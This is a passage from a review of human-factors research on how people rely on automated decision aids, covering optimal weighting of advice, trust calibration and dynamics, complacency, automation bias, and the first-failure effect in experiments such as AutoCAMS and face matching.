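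To get the most from a yes/no aid, a person should require less evidence for the aid's answer and more for the opposite one. If the two answers are equally common and the aid is right 93% of the time, the odds are about 14 to 1 that its answer is correct, so the person should overrule it only when their own evidence favours the other answer by more than that. Someone with a *d*′ of 1.5 rarely has evidence that strong. Even if they combined the advice with their own judgement perfectly, they would overrule only about 16% of the aid's wrong answers and fewer than 1% of its right ones, by the method in *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, the supplement to a 2025 experiment.

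Meyer and Kuchar calculated that people who give a weak aid's advice too much weight can do worse than they would alone, and that people who give a strong aid's advice too little weight will do worse than the aid would alone.

### Seven strategies compared with what people do

*Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) compared people's results with the predictions of seven strategies for using an aid's advice. In three experiments, 113 adults judged whether images contained more blue or more orange dots. The split was close because each dot had only a 52% chance of being the dominant colour. Participants judged 100 images alone and 100 with an aid that was right 93% of the time (a *d*′ of 3). The instructions stated this percentage. Participants could look at each image for as long as they liked, and they learned after every trial whether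 they had been right.

In the table, a positive number means that people did worse than the strategy would have done.

| Strategy | What the person does | Predicted minus observed *d*′ |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | Averages both sets of evidence, weighted by sensitivity | +1.00 |
| Uniform weighting | Averages both sets of evidence with equal weights | +0.92 |
| Optimal contingent criterion | Demands less evidence for the aid's answer, by the ideal amount | +0.69 |
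| No/no | Answers "orange" if either of the two favours orange | +0.46 |
| Best decides | Leaves every decision to whichever of the two is more sensitive | +0.29 |
| Probability matching | Follows the aid in 93% of disagreements | +0.11 |
| Coin flip | Settles each disagreement at random | −0.27 |

The aid raised participants' accuracy from about 84% to about 90%, but they would have scored 93% by copying every answer it gave. Their sensitivity (*d*′) rose by 0.54, about a third of the gain they would have made by optimally weighting the aid's advice and their own judgement.

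In the first and third experiments, the aid also showed a number for the strength of its evidence, as in "Orange 2.14", and participants knew that a higher number meant the aid was more likely to be right. They gained 0.48 and 0.58 in *d*′ with these numbers and 0.55 without them, so they seem to have made little use of the numbers. Bartlett and McCarley doubt that this was because the right weights were hard to work out, since equal weights would have done almost as well.

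Although probability matching came closest to the observed *d*′, participants were probably not using it. Probability matching would have meant following the aid in 93% of disagreements, but participants contradicted it much more often than that implies. Their thresholds moved in the direction of the advice, but only about half as far as they should have.

Two explanations fitted the data about equally well. Everyone may shift their threshold too little, or people may settle disagreements with the aid at random, each with their own rate of giving in, anywhere from never to always. Bartlett and McCarley prefer the first explanation because they find it unlikely that people have no common tendency, but Schuler and Yang's participants did differ that much in how often they followed alarms without checking. Varying how clear the images are would be a better test. People who shift a threshold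 should overrule the aid mainly when their own evidence is strong, while people who give in at random should overrule it just as often when they are unsure.

People also shift their thresholds too little when no aid is involved. Meyer and Kuchar cite studies of quality inspectors, readers of dental X-rays and military observers who adjusted too little to how common signals were or how serious each error was. This tendency can't be the whole explanation, though, because *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, a conference abstract about the same kind of task, reports that pairs of people combined their judgements much more efficiently than a person and an aid did.

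### Better aids leave more unused

In the doctoral thesis *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (2018), people performed closest to the optimum with the least reliable aid, which was right 60% of the time. This was only because the best way to use such an aid is to almost ignore it.

*Leaving money on the table* (2025) varied the aid's reliability and the task's difficulty among 127 participants. They fell furthest below the optimum when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest, the conditions in which they had the most to gain from following it. The shortfall may be larger in realistic tasks. In *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2021), people searching baggage images fell much further below the optimum than people had in an abstract task.

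Border officers often have to match faces, deciding whether a traveller is the person in a passport photograph. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024) had 160 people judge 40 pairs of unfamiliar faces alone and another 40 with the decisions of a simulated recognition system. The system was right on 38 of the 40 pairs, and participants knew that its accuracy was 95%. They averaged 82.2% alone and 91.3% with the system, which is still below the 95% the system achieved by itself.

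If the person's errors and the system's were independent, an ideal user with the same ability would have scored about 96%, only one point more than by copying the system's answers. Most of these participants' possible gain therefore came from accepting the system's 38 correct answers, and on average they must have rejected at least one or two of them.

They did so even though, before the aided trials, they had estimated the system's accuracy at 88% on average and their own at 64%. They also expected to score only 81.5% with its help, and 127 of the 160 predicted a score below 95%. They may have judged each pair mainly by how it looked to them. Someone who accepts that a system is usually right can still find it hard to answer "same" when two faces look obviously different.

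In earlier experiments with a harder test, 101 participants improved from 75.8% to 85.0% with a system that was right 97.6% of the time. They were still nearly 13 points below the system, compared with about four in the 2024 experiment. This fits the finding that people waste more of an aid's help when the aid is better and the task harder, although the two tests used different faces. In *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task*, Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues (2024) reanalysed five earlier face-matching experiments and found that people again performed closest to the least efficient strategies.

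### How advice enters a decision

Accuracy shows how much the advice influenced people but little about how it did so. Evidence-accumulation models use response times as well as accuracy. For the radar task, such a model has two counters, called accumulators, one for "conflict" and one for "no conflict". Each starts at a low level and rises as the person takes in information about the aircraft. The first to reach its threshold determines the answer. The starting levels and speeds vary randomly from trial to trial, so the wrong accumulator sometimes gets there first. Higher thresholds make decisions slower but more accurate.

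Advice could speed up the accumulator for the answer it favours (excitation) or slow down the other one (inhibition), and it could also change the thresholds. With strong excitation, advice can trigger a response by itself, pushing an accumulator to its threshold before the person has taken in anything about the aircraft. Inhibition cannot do this, because one accumulator still has to reach its threshold on evidence from the screen.

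In an invented example, two aircraft are in conflict and both accumulators have a threshold of 100 units. The "conflict" accumulator rises by 40 units a second and the "no conflict" accumulator by 25, so without advice the person answers "conflict" after 2.5 seconds. The table shows when each accumulator would reach its threshold if advice changed the speed of one accumulator by 12 units a second.

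| Effect of the advice | Right advice: "conflict" | Wrong advice: "no conflict" |
|---|---|---|
| Inhibition | Conflict 2.5 s, no conflict 7.7 s | Conflict 3.6 s, no conflict 4.0 s |
| Excitation | Conflict 1.9 s, no conflict 4.0 s | Conflict 2.5 s, no conflict 2.7 s |

The accumulator for the correct answer wins in every cell, but wrong advice narrows its lead, so random variation would more often change the result. The two mechanisms affect response times differently. With inhibition, correct advice makes people more accurate but no faster, and wrong advice slows their correct answers. With excitation, correct advice makes people faster.

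In *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse* (2021), Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues fitted this kind of model to a conflict-detection experiment. Each of the 24 participants made 2,400 decisions about pairs of aircraft, half alone and half with an aid that was right 90% of the time. They had eight seconds for each decision.

| | Accuracy | Time for correct answers |
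|---|---|---|
| No aid | 89% | 2.0 s |
| Right advice | 94% | 2.1 s |
| Wrong advice | 73% | 2.5 s |

Decisions were no faster with correct advice but almost half a second slower with incorrect advice, as expected if advice works through inhibition. Inhibition was also the main effect in the fitted model. Excitation was present but much weaker, and the thresholds hardly changed. Strickland and colleagues also tested a version in which each recommendation moved the thresholds, and found no support for it.

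This seems to conflict with Bartlett and McCarley's preferred explanation, that the advice changes how much evidence people need before they answer. But their analysis used only people's answers, which cannot show whether advice changed the amount of evidence needed or how quickly it built up, because either change would make people agree with the aid more often.

The aid in this experiment was about as accurate as the participants, and the instructions warned that accepting wrong advice would be much worse than rejecting right advice. Both gave participants reason to rely mainly on their own judgement. The group's follow-up, *Automated decision aids* (2023), therefore compared an aid that was right 75% of the time with one that was right 95% of the time. Participants treated the 75% aid mainly as an adviser. With the 95% aid, they also accumulated evidence directly from the advice, so the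 aid acted more like a trigger. Its advice had larger effects on their choices and response times.

The researchers inferred these roles from choices and response times. The model fits suggest that a reliable aid can partly take over a decision, but only a record of where participants looked could show how often they answered without examining the aircraft.

### Learning how reliable an aid is

People can adjust to an aid's reliability only if they know what it is. Bartlett and McCarley told their participants how reliable the aid was, but at work people often have to learn this from experience, and it may change. Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, reanalysed three experiments in which students classified ships with an aid's help. After each ship, the students saw whether the aid had been right and estimated the chance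 that it would be right next time. In most conditions the aid's reliability changed without warning, in some between 95% and 55%. The students' estimates followed these changes but lagged behind them.

The researchers compared seven accounts of this learning. The simplest successful one was the delta rule, in which people move their estimate part of the way towards the latest result:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (result − old estimate).

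The result is 1 if the aid was right and 0 if it was wrong, and α sets the speed of learning. A version with two learning speeds fitted best in seven of the eight conditions. In this version, a person keeps one estimate that changes slowly and one that changes quickly, and uses the slow one unless the two are far apart.

Typical fitted values were about 0.03 for the slow speed, 0.35 for the fast speed and 0.3 for the gap between the two estimates that makes a person switch from the slow one to the fast one. If both estimates start at 80%, one error by the aid lowers the slow estimate to 78% and the fast one to 52%. The gap is still below 0.3, so the person reports 78%. A second error lowers the estimates to 75% and 34%, which widens the gap to more than 0.3, so the person reports 34%. One correct answer then narrows the gap enough that the person reports the slow estimate again, which is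 now 76%.

Not everyone learned this way. Among the students whose data clearly favoured one account, the account with no learning fitted best for 7% to 47%, depending on the condition. The analysis also concerns what people said about the aid, but if they act on these estimates, two errors in a row could make them reject good advice they would have accepted a minute earlier.

### Too little and too much use in the same person

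In most of these experiments, people underuse good aids, while in experiments on wrong advice, they follow it too readily. Both results can come from the same habit, because the more a person leans towards the advice, the more they gain when it is right and lose when it is wrong. In the 2021 conflict-detection experiment, the participants who gained most from right advice also tended to lose most from wrong advice (*r* = .79).

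The same experiment shows why neither result settles whether people rely too much on the advice. Its bonus scheme gave one point for a correct answer and deducted one for rejecting correct advice and nine for accepting wrong advice. The table compares how participants used the aid with four alternatives. The figures for the two ideal users assume that their errors are independent of the aid's.

| | Accuracy, right advice | Accuracy, wrong advice | Overall accuracy | Points per 100 decisions |
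|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy every recommendation | 100% | 0% | 90% | 0 |
| Ignore the aid | 89% | 89% | 89% | 69 |
| What participants did | 94% | 73% | 92% | 62 |
| Ideal user, for accuracy | 98% | 63% | 95% | 60 |
| Ideal user, for points | 93% | 84% | 92% | 71 |

Participants used the aid too little to reach 95% accuracy, which would have required accepting more of its wrong advice. But they would have earned more points by ignoring it altogether. They could not have worked out the best strategy because they did not know the exact penalties. A designer also has to choose whether to judge decisions by accuracy or by the consequences of errors. If admitting an impostor is much worse than delaying an honest traveller, a border officer should reject some matches that an officer aiming only for accuracy would accept.

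Leaning towards the advice is also different from not looking at the evidence. Bartlett and McCarley's participants had one task and no time limit, so they could form their own opinion and give it too much weight. People with other work to do may never form one. Automation bias, which means using an aid's output instead of searching for and weighing information oneself, is then a more likely source of error. A very accurate aid may have the same effect even when people have no other work. Meyer and Kuchar describe an early experiment in which people listened for a faint sound with help from a visual cue. Participants mostly gave the cue too little weight. When it was highly accurate, however, they seemed to listen less carefully and follow it more, although they could still have learned more from the sound alone than from the cue.

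## Trust: how it forms and how far it governs use

Researchers often attribute misuse (following an aid too readily) to too much trust, and disuse (ignoring it) to too little. But Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), point out that trust is an attitude and does not always determine what a person does. A pilot may trust an autopilot but have no time to set it up, and an overworked controller may follow warnings they distrust because they can't check them all.

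### Faults in a simulated plant

In the early 1990s Lee and Moray had people run a simulated pasteurization plant. Participants could control the equipment by hand or leave it to automatic controllers, and they rated their trust in the controllers and their confidence in their own manual control. The controllers did the work themselves rather than giving advice, but later research on trust in decision aids draws heavily on these experiments.

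When a controller developed a fault, trust fell over several trials, and it also took time to recover. Lee and See describe the change as exponential, with the largest part coming first. A simple version of such a rule is

new trust = old trust + *k* × (trust that current performance supports − old trust),

which has the same form as the delta rule for learning an aid's reliability. Suppose *k* is 0.4 and an operator's trust is 8 out of 10 when a fault lowers the supported level to 3. Trust falls to 6.0, 4.8 and 4.1 over the next three trials. If an engineer then repairs the fault, it rises to 5.6, 6.6 and 7.2, so three trials after the repair the operator still trusts the controller less than before.

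Trust would eventually return to 8 under this rule, but it did not fully recover in Lee and Moray's plant. Lee and See suggest that operators who had switched to manual control could no longer see how well the automatic controller worked. This should be less of a problem with a decision aid, because people who ignore its advice still see it and can notice an improvement if they learn the right answers.

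Operators tended to use a controller when they trusted it more than their own manual control, and to work by hand when they trusted themselves more, so trust in the controller alone did not explain when they took over. Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, fitted a time-series model based on ratings of trust and self-confidence, which accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in the use of three controllers. Those figures overstate what the ratings alone explain. The model also had a term for each person's bias towards manual or automatic control, and models of this type use past behaviour to predict the next choice, so they fit well when people carry on as before.

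People can misjudge their own abilities as badly as they misjudge automation. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment by Liu, Fuld and Wickens in which people were more confident in themselves than in automation that performed exactly as well as they did. They also cite a study of a car navigation aid in which the aid's errors reduced trust more among drivers in a familiar city than among drivers in an unfamiliar one.

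Comparing people's trust in automation with their self-confidence is a poorer guide to how they treat individual pieces of advice than to whether they hand over a task. Carragher, Sturman and Hancock's participants rejected correct answers from a face-matching system that they considered more accurate than themselves. An operator who hands a pump over to automation makes one decision for a period of work, but someone matching faces has new evidence for each pair.

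### Calibration

Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Trust above that level may lead to misuse, and trust below it to disuse. They also define resolution as how much trust changes when capability changes. If an aid improves from 50% to 100% reliable and a person's trust rating rises only from 60 to 65, resolution is poor. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function of the automation or a particular moment.

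Trust can be well calibrated on average and still have poor specificity. Suppose a conflict detector is right 95% of the time in clear weather and 70% of the time in storms, and a fifth of its cases occur in storms. Its overall reliability is then 90%. A controller who expects 90% reliability in all weather is perfectly calibrated overall, but trusts the detector too much in storms and slightly too little in clear weather.

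Calibration is also hard to measure with an ordinary trust questionnaire. A rating of six out of seven does not mean that someone expects 86% of the answers to be correct, so it can't be compared directly with an aid's reliability of 80%. Skitka avoided this problem by asking people to estimate how often the aid failed. Asking people whether their trust is about right is a weaker substitute, because their answer may be wrong for the same reason as their trust. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* (2026) acknowledges this limitation in its own measure.

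### Why one error can cost so much trust

In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) ran three studies in which students looked for a camouflaged soldier in pictures of terrain, with help from an automated aid. At first, the students considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless the researchers had told them why it might err. Students who knew the reason trusted and relied on the aid more, even when that trust was unwarranted.

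A common explanation for the first result is that people expect machines to be perfect, so they notice errors more than correct answers, which only confirm what they already assumed. Zhang and colleagues give this "perfect automation" belief as a possible reason why people often underestimate the reliability of imperfect aids. Muir and Moray (1996) found that any sign of incompetence in a plant's automation reduced operators' trust, even when it did not affect the plant's performance.

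A steep fall in trust after one error can be reasonable. Suppose a new user thinks there is a 90% chance that an aid is sound and right 95% of the time, and a 10% chance that it is faulty and right only half the time. The user should then expect it to be right in 90.5% of cases. If its first answer is wrong, then by Bayes' rule the probability that it is faulty rises to 53%, and its expected reliability falls to 71%. It then takes four correct answers in a row to bring expected reliability back above 90.5%. A careful reasoner who is unsure whether the aid works would therefore lose trust quickly and regain it slowly. The same fall would be much harder to justify after hundreds of trials, or if the user already knew the aid's true reliability.

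According to Lee and See, a small fault with unpredictable effects lowers trust more than a large but constant one. This reaction may be reasonable, because an operator can correct for a thermometer that always reads three degrees too high, but not for one that is sometimes a degree too high and sometimes a degree too low.

This may partly explain why the students in Dzindolet and colleagues' studies responded so well when told why the aid made errors. If they knew which kinds of pictures the aid was likely to get wrong, they could distrust it on those and follow it on the rest. But the explanation also raised trust when it was unwarranted, so it seems to have worked partly by reassuring them. A designer who judged the explanation only by trust ratings would wrongly count that unwarranted trust as a success.

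### What the pooled studies show

Schaefer and colleagues' *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (2016) drew on 164 comparisons between groups or conditions from 30 studies, and 63 correlations from 16 studies.

| Factors | Average difference in trust (standard deviations) | Average correlation with trust |
|---|---|---|
| All | +0.48 | +0.34 |
| Related to the person | +0.49 | +0.16 |
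| Related to the automation | +0.53 | +0.41 |

An effect of 0.48 means that the average person in the condition with higher trust gave a higher rating than about 68% of people in the other condition. In the correlational studies, features of the automation accounted for about 17% of the variance in trust, and features of the person accounted for about 3%. In the comparisons, the two had nearly equal effects. There were too few results on the environment to calculate an average.

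The overall figure is of little use to a designer because it averages many different factors and does not show how much trust would change if, for instance, an aid became ten points more reliable. It also does not describe behaviour. Yang, Schemanske and Searle point out in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) that most earlier studies measured trust with a questionnaire at the end of the experiment. A single final rating cannot show how trust formed, or whether it changed before or after the person's behaviour did.

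### When reliability changes

Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, measured trust and dependence repeatedly in the same people. Their 80 participants judged whether images contained more blue or more orange squares, when the split was 51 to 49. On each of 300 trials, participants gave an answer, saw the aid's recommendation and gave a final answer. For half the participants, the aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% in ten-point steps, and for the other half it fell from 100% to 50%. Participants never learned whether any answer was right. Every ten trials, they rated how much they agreed that they could trust the system.

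Holland and colleagues defined dependence as the share of disagreements in which a participant switched to the aid's answer. In the fitted trends, dependence rose by about 10 percentage points in one group and fell by about 15 in the other. The difference between the two trends was significant (*p* < .001), though neither trend was significant by itself. Trust ratings did not detectably change in either group.

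Holland and colleagues conclude that dependence can change independently of trust. A simpler explanation is that participants may not have changed how they treated the aid. When an aid is more reliable, the person is wrong in a larger share of their disagreements with it, and people tend to be less sure of their wrong answers. Suppose someone is right 70% of the time alone, and switches in 40% of disagreements when their first answer was right and 50% when it was wrong. With a 50% reliable aid, their first answer is wrong in 30% of disagreements, so they switch 43% of the time. With a perfect aid, their first answer is wrong in every disagreement, so they switch 50% of the time. Measured dependence rises by seven points even if the person notices no difference between the aids. Comparing how often participants switched from right and from wrong first answers would show how much of the trend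 this explains.

Participants in that experiment had little reason to revise their trust, since they never saw which answers were correct. *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (Holland and Neyedli, 2025) repeated the design with another 80 people and gave them the right answer after every trial. Trust still did not follow reliability. The group that started with the perfect aid trusted it more throughout than the other group trusted theirs, apparently even at the end, when the first group's aid was no better than chance and the other group's was perfect.

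This fits earlier evidence, reviewed by Lee and See, that first experiences have a lasting effect. But in the test of the group difference, each person's ratings from different blocks seem to have been treated as ratings from different people. The test has 452 error degrees of freedom, compared with 78 for the same number of participants in 2024. Treating the ratings this way would make the difference look more certain than it is. Holland and Neyedli did not measure dependence directly either. They infer that participants grew complacent because accuracy rose and fell with the aid's reliability, but this would also happen if participants always gave the advice the same weight.

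Results from the same laboratory also differ on whether trust rises or falls. In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability* (2024), Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues used a similar task without the initial answer or feedback. Trust fell in both groups, including the one whose aid became more reliable.

Some of this insensitivity may be due to chance, which makes small changes in reliability hard to see. Over ten trials, an aid that is 80% reliable will make three or more errors about 32% of the time, and one that is 70% reliable will make two or fewer about 38% of the time, so even someone who counted every error could easily confuse them. *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Robot Reliability Changes* (2024) reports that people's detection of changes also differs from what these probabilities predict. But chance can't explain why trust stayed flat in the feedback experiment,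 because a perfect aid and one that is right half the time differ by about five errors in ten trials.

The wording of the question may matter more. The students in the ship-classification experiments that Strickland and colleagues reanalysed also had feedback, and their estimates of the aid's reliability did follow its changes, though they were more likely to register large ones. Among those whose data clearly favoured one account of learning, the account with no learning fitted best for 47% when reliability dropped from 90% to 70%, and for 26% when it dropped to 50%. The statement "I can trust the automated system" is vaguer than an estimate of reliability, and a person might keep agreeing with it for reasons unrelated to the aid's recent record.

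### Pilots who did not use what they trusted

*The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) compared trust ratings with logged use of automation. Seventeen US Army aviators managed four tasks at once and could hand any of them to automation that was 70% or 90% reliable. Neither their general inclination to trust technology nor their trust in this system, rated after each five-minute trial, predicted how long they used it. The automation's reliability also had no detectable effect on how long they used it. They handed over tracking and resource management more often than the other two tasks, and were more likely to accept a prompt to use the automation when they reported a higher workload.

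With so few people, Ranes and colleagues could have missed a moderate relationship, and participants had only five minutes to tell 70% from 90%. The contrast with the pasteurization plant is still surprising, because people in both experiments decided when to switch automation on. One likely reason for the difference is that Lee and Moray introduced faults and tracked changes in each operator's trust ratings. Differences between people's ratings partly reflect how they use the scale, but a drop from 8 to 4 in one operator's trust is informative even if another operator would have rated the same opinion a 6.

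Trust and dependence can move in opposite directions. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025) explains that when a task gets harder, people may depend on an aid more because they doubt themselves, but trust it less because it makes more errors. A designer who saw only the falling trust ratings might expect people to abandon the aid when they were actually following it more.

### What a trust rating can stand in for

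Trust ratings are a reasonable measure of how someone's opinion of an aid changes after a fault, a repair or an explanation. They may also help predict when that person will switch an automatic controller on or off, if the researcher also measures the person's self-confidence. They cannot replace a log of what the person did or an estimate of the aid's reliability, which can change differently from trust after the same errors. Muir and Moray found that operators monitored automation less when they trusted it more, but later evidence for that link is weak.

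The most important skill in using an aid that is sometimes wrong is telling its good advice from its bad, and even an ideal trust rating would not measure it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments with AI advisers and separates depending on advice from depending on it appropriately, which requires this skill. Suppose two people use an 80% reliable aid on 100 two-choice decisions. Both estimate its reliability at exactly 80%, so their trust is equally well calibrated, and both follow it 80 times. One rejects the 20 wrong recommendations and gets every decision right. The other rejects 20 at random, of which about 16 were correct, and gets only about 68 right.

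## Checking the advice: effort, attention and missed errors

People usually have to check an aid's advice against the raw data if they want to reject only the bad advice. An error by the aid can still mislead them if they don't look at the data, look without taking them in, or see that they contradict the aid and follow it anyway. These failures lead to the same wrong decision but need different remedies. Moving a gauge closer to the alarm might help someone who never looks at the gauge, but not someone who reads it correctly and then defers to the aid.

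Complacency means checking an automated system less than its reliability and the stakes warrant. Researchers long treated it as a separate problem from automation bias, in which people rely on the aid's output instead of searching for information themselves. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) combined the two literatures and argued that both problems depend largely on where people direct their attention.

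### When people do not look

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people do three tasks at once in a simulated cockpit: tracking a target, managing fuel and watching engine gauges. An automated system dealt with most of the engine faults, and participants had to catch the ones it missed. They caught 33% of these when the system's reliability stayed constant and 82% when it alternated between high and low. When watching the gauges was their only task, they caught nearly all of them. So the faults were easy to see, and people missed them because they were attending to the other tasks. The changes in reliability may have helped by giving people repeated reasons to check the gauges.

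In Skitka's flight simulation, participants with an automated aid missed an average of 2.44 (41%) of the six events it failed to announce, while participants without the aid missed 0.18 (3%). Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 (about 65%) of its six wrong directives, although gauges and a map on the same screen contradicted them. Only one participant followed none of the wrong directives, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

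The aid still raised the overall score from 84 to 89 correct responses out of 100, because people with the aid did much better on the 88 events it handled correctly. It did not improve their tracking or make the work seem easier.

Participants who thought the aid often gave wrong directives followed fewer of them (*r* = −.44). In the written summary, Skitka reverses this, saying that people who considered the aid most reliable made the fewest errors. People who checked the gauges would also have noticed more of the aid's mistakes, so the correlation doesn't show that suspicion made people check. Participants who felt the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and waypoints missed more events (*r* = .44) and followed more wrong directives (*r* = .66).

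Neither experiment recorded what people looked at, so neither can show whether those who followed a wrong directive had checked the gauges first.

### Measuring a check

To measure checking, researchers in Berlin hid the raw data in AutoCAMS, their simulated life-support system, which was also used in the sleep-loss experiment. A tank level, flow rate or graph appears only when the participant clicks on it, and disappears after ten seconds. The software logs every click, so the researchers know which readings a person opened between the alarm and the repair order.

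Researchers compare the readings a person clicks to open with those that a complete check requires. Suppose the aid diagnoses a fault that leaves the nitrogen flow at its standard level, and a similar fault would lower the flow. Someone who opens the tank level but not the flow rate cannot tell the two faults apart, and scores 50% if a complete check requires both readings. In the 2012 version of the task, the simplest faults required two readings and moderately complex ones required three or four. The hardest required two readings and two trial adjustments of the controls, to see how the system responded. The researchers also kept a broader score that included readings that were useful but not strictly necessary.

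*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) analysed data from 23 engineering students who used AutoCAMS with an aid that announced faults, diagnosed them and suggested how to deal with them. All the students knew the aid could fail. It handled nine faults correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the fourteenth, and 74% of the students followed the wrong diagnosis.

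Students who caught the wrong diagnosis had opened 89% of the relevant readings during the first nine faults, while those who followed it had opened only 49%. The aid was still working properly during those faults, so the difference was not a reaction to the error. This is good evidence that habitually incomplete checking makes people more likely to follow bad advice. But a fifth of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to reject it.

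Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, found many more people like this. They gave 42 students one of three aids, and another 14 students worked without one. The simplest aid named the fault, the second also listed the steps for responding to it, and the third carried out those steps once the student confirmed the diagnosis. Each aid gave 18 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one.

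The students checked thoroughly while the aid was right, opening about 93.5% of the necessary readings. Over time they dropped only readings that were useful but unnecessary, which looks more like growing skill than carelessness. They checked slightly less when checking took more work, completing 97.6% of the necessary steps for the simplest faults, 93.1% for moderately complex ones and 91.1% for the hardest. On the hardest faults, students with the most automated aid tended to skip the trial adjustments.

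Even so, 18 of the 42 students with an aid followed the wrong diagnosis, while only one of the 14 without an aid got that fault wrong. The share who followed the wrong diagnosis was 43% with the simplest aid, 50% with the second and 36% with the most automated, but these differences were not significant. The targeting experiment by Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman did find that the kind of aid mattered, but all three AutoCAMS aids presented the same wrong diagnosis. With 14 students per aid, a moderate difference could also have gone undetected.

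Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) report in *Misuse of automation* that the share of participants who followed the aid's wrong diagnosis ranged from 20% to 75% across earlier studies using the same simulation, AutoCAMS. With a range this wide, designers should not treat any one figure as the normal rate.

### Looking without seeing

In Manzey and colleagues' experiment, 18 students followed the wrong diagnosis, although 11 of them had opened everything they needed to reject it. At most 35 students checked that fault completely (these 11 and the 24 who caught the error), so at least 31% of those who made a complete check still followed the wrong diagnosis.

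Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had during earlier faults, presumably because they noticed a conflict and stopped to work it out. Those who followed the wrong diagnosis spent no longer than usual, which suggests that they opened the readings without taking them in. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing" and compare it to inattentional blindness, in which people fail to notice something in plain view because their attention is elsewhere. After 18 diagnoses that matched the data, some students may have been opening the readings out of habit.

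To test this idea, the researchers ran a second experiment with 88 students and the most automated aid. They stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, then asked which readings the student had opened and what these had shown. Eleven students had accepted the diagnosis, and six of them had not opened all the necessary readings. The other five had opened them all, but four could not correctly report what they had seen. Only one knew that the readings contradicted the aid, and that student could not give a clear reason for following it. Of the 77 who had rejected the diagnosis, only four could not recall everything they had checked.

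Three of the four students with faulty recall said that the nitrogen flow had been at its standard level, as the wrong diagnosis implied, when it was much lower. They may never have taken in the true value, as the researchers believe, or they may have accepted the diagnosis and then filled in the reading that went with it. A recall test cannot separate these explanations, even immediately after the decision.

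Professional pilots make similar mistakes of memory. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) tested pilots of highly computerized aircraft in simulated flights with automation failures. When the pilots later explained their decisions, they were likely to remember cues they would have expected to see but that had not appeared. An investigator who asks a pilot after an incident whether the other instruments agreed with the warning may therefore get a sincere but false answer.

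### Seeing the conflict and following the aid

Only one of the 11 students in the second AutoCAMS experiment clearly recognized the conflict and deferred to the aid. Skitka looked for this kind of deference with written scenarios, so that participants could not miss either source of information. In one, 70 students imagined flying an aircraft after a loud bang. A computer told them to shut down the first engine, but the gauges indicated the second was failing. They made 18 choices, each with a stated reliability for the computer and for the gauges.

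Skitka scored each choice +1 for following the computer and −1 for following the gauges. The average was 0.01, and the students generally chose whichever source was more reliable. Another 69 students, who answered similar questions about a car that might be overheating, averaged −0.01. Skitka concluded that people in the flight simulation had probably followed wrong directives because they failed to check the instruments. If they had been discounting the instruments in favour of the computer, the students should have shown the same preference in the scenarios.

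This is reasonable evidence against a general preference for computers. However, the average for the aircraft scenario hides individual preferences. The most common scores were −0.33 and +0.33, so some students leaned towards the gauges and others towards the computer. The scenarios also gave students the exact reliability of each source and no other tasks to do. A pilot whose gauge contradicts a warning may not know which to believe, and may have only a few seconds to decide.

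### What a first failure teaches

Bahner and colleagues tested whether experiencing an aid's failures improves checking more than a warning does. All their students heard the same warning that the aid could fail. During training, it missed two of the ten faults for half of the students and worked perfectly for the other half.

The students who had seen the aid miss faults watched the system more closely when no alarm was on, opening 19 readings a minute compared with 14 for the students who had only heard the warning. When the aid first missed a fault in the main session, 18% of them missed it too, compared with 80% of the other group. But they checked the aid's diagnoses no more thoroughly than the other group, and were just as likely to follow the wrong one.

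An earlier experiment from the same laboratory found the reverse. Wrong diagnoses during training made students check later diagnoses more carefully, but did not make them watch more closely for faults that the aid might miss. Students apparently learned to doubt only the function that had failed, so training would have to include both missed faults and wrong diagnoses.

By the second missed fault in the main session, the groups no longer differed. The warned group had apparently learned as much from the aid's first miss as the other group had from the training. People are worst at catching an aid's first error and better once they have seen it fail, which researchers call the first-failure effect.

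Manzey and colleagues tested the effect more carefully in their second AutoCAMS experiment. Half of the students received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, and all of them received one at the end, after either five or 20 correct diagnoses. The table shows how many students followed the final wrong diagnosis.

| | After five correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
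| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Of the 44 students who had never seen the aid fail, nine followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had. Manzey and colleagues report this difference as significant at *p* < .03, but their chi-square test is only approximate with so few errors, and an exact test gives a *p*-value of about .05. The benefit of seeing the aid fail is plausible and fits Bahner and colleagues' results, but the evidence for it is weaker than the published *p*-value indicates.

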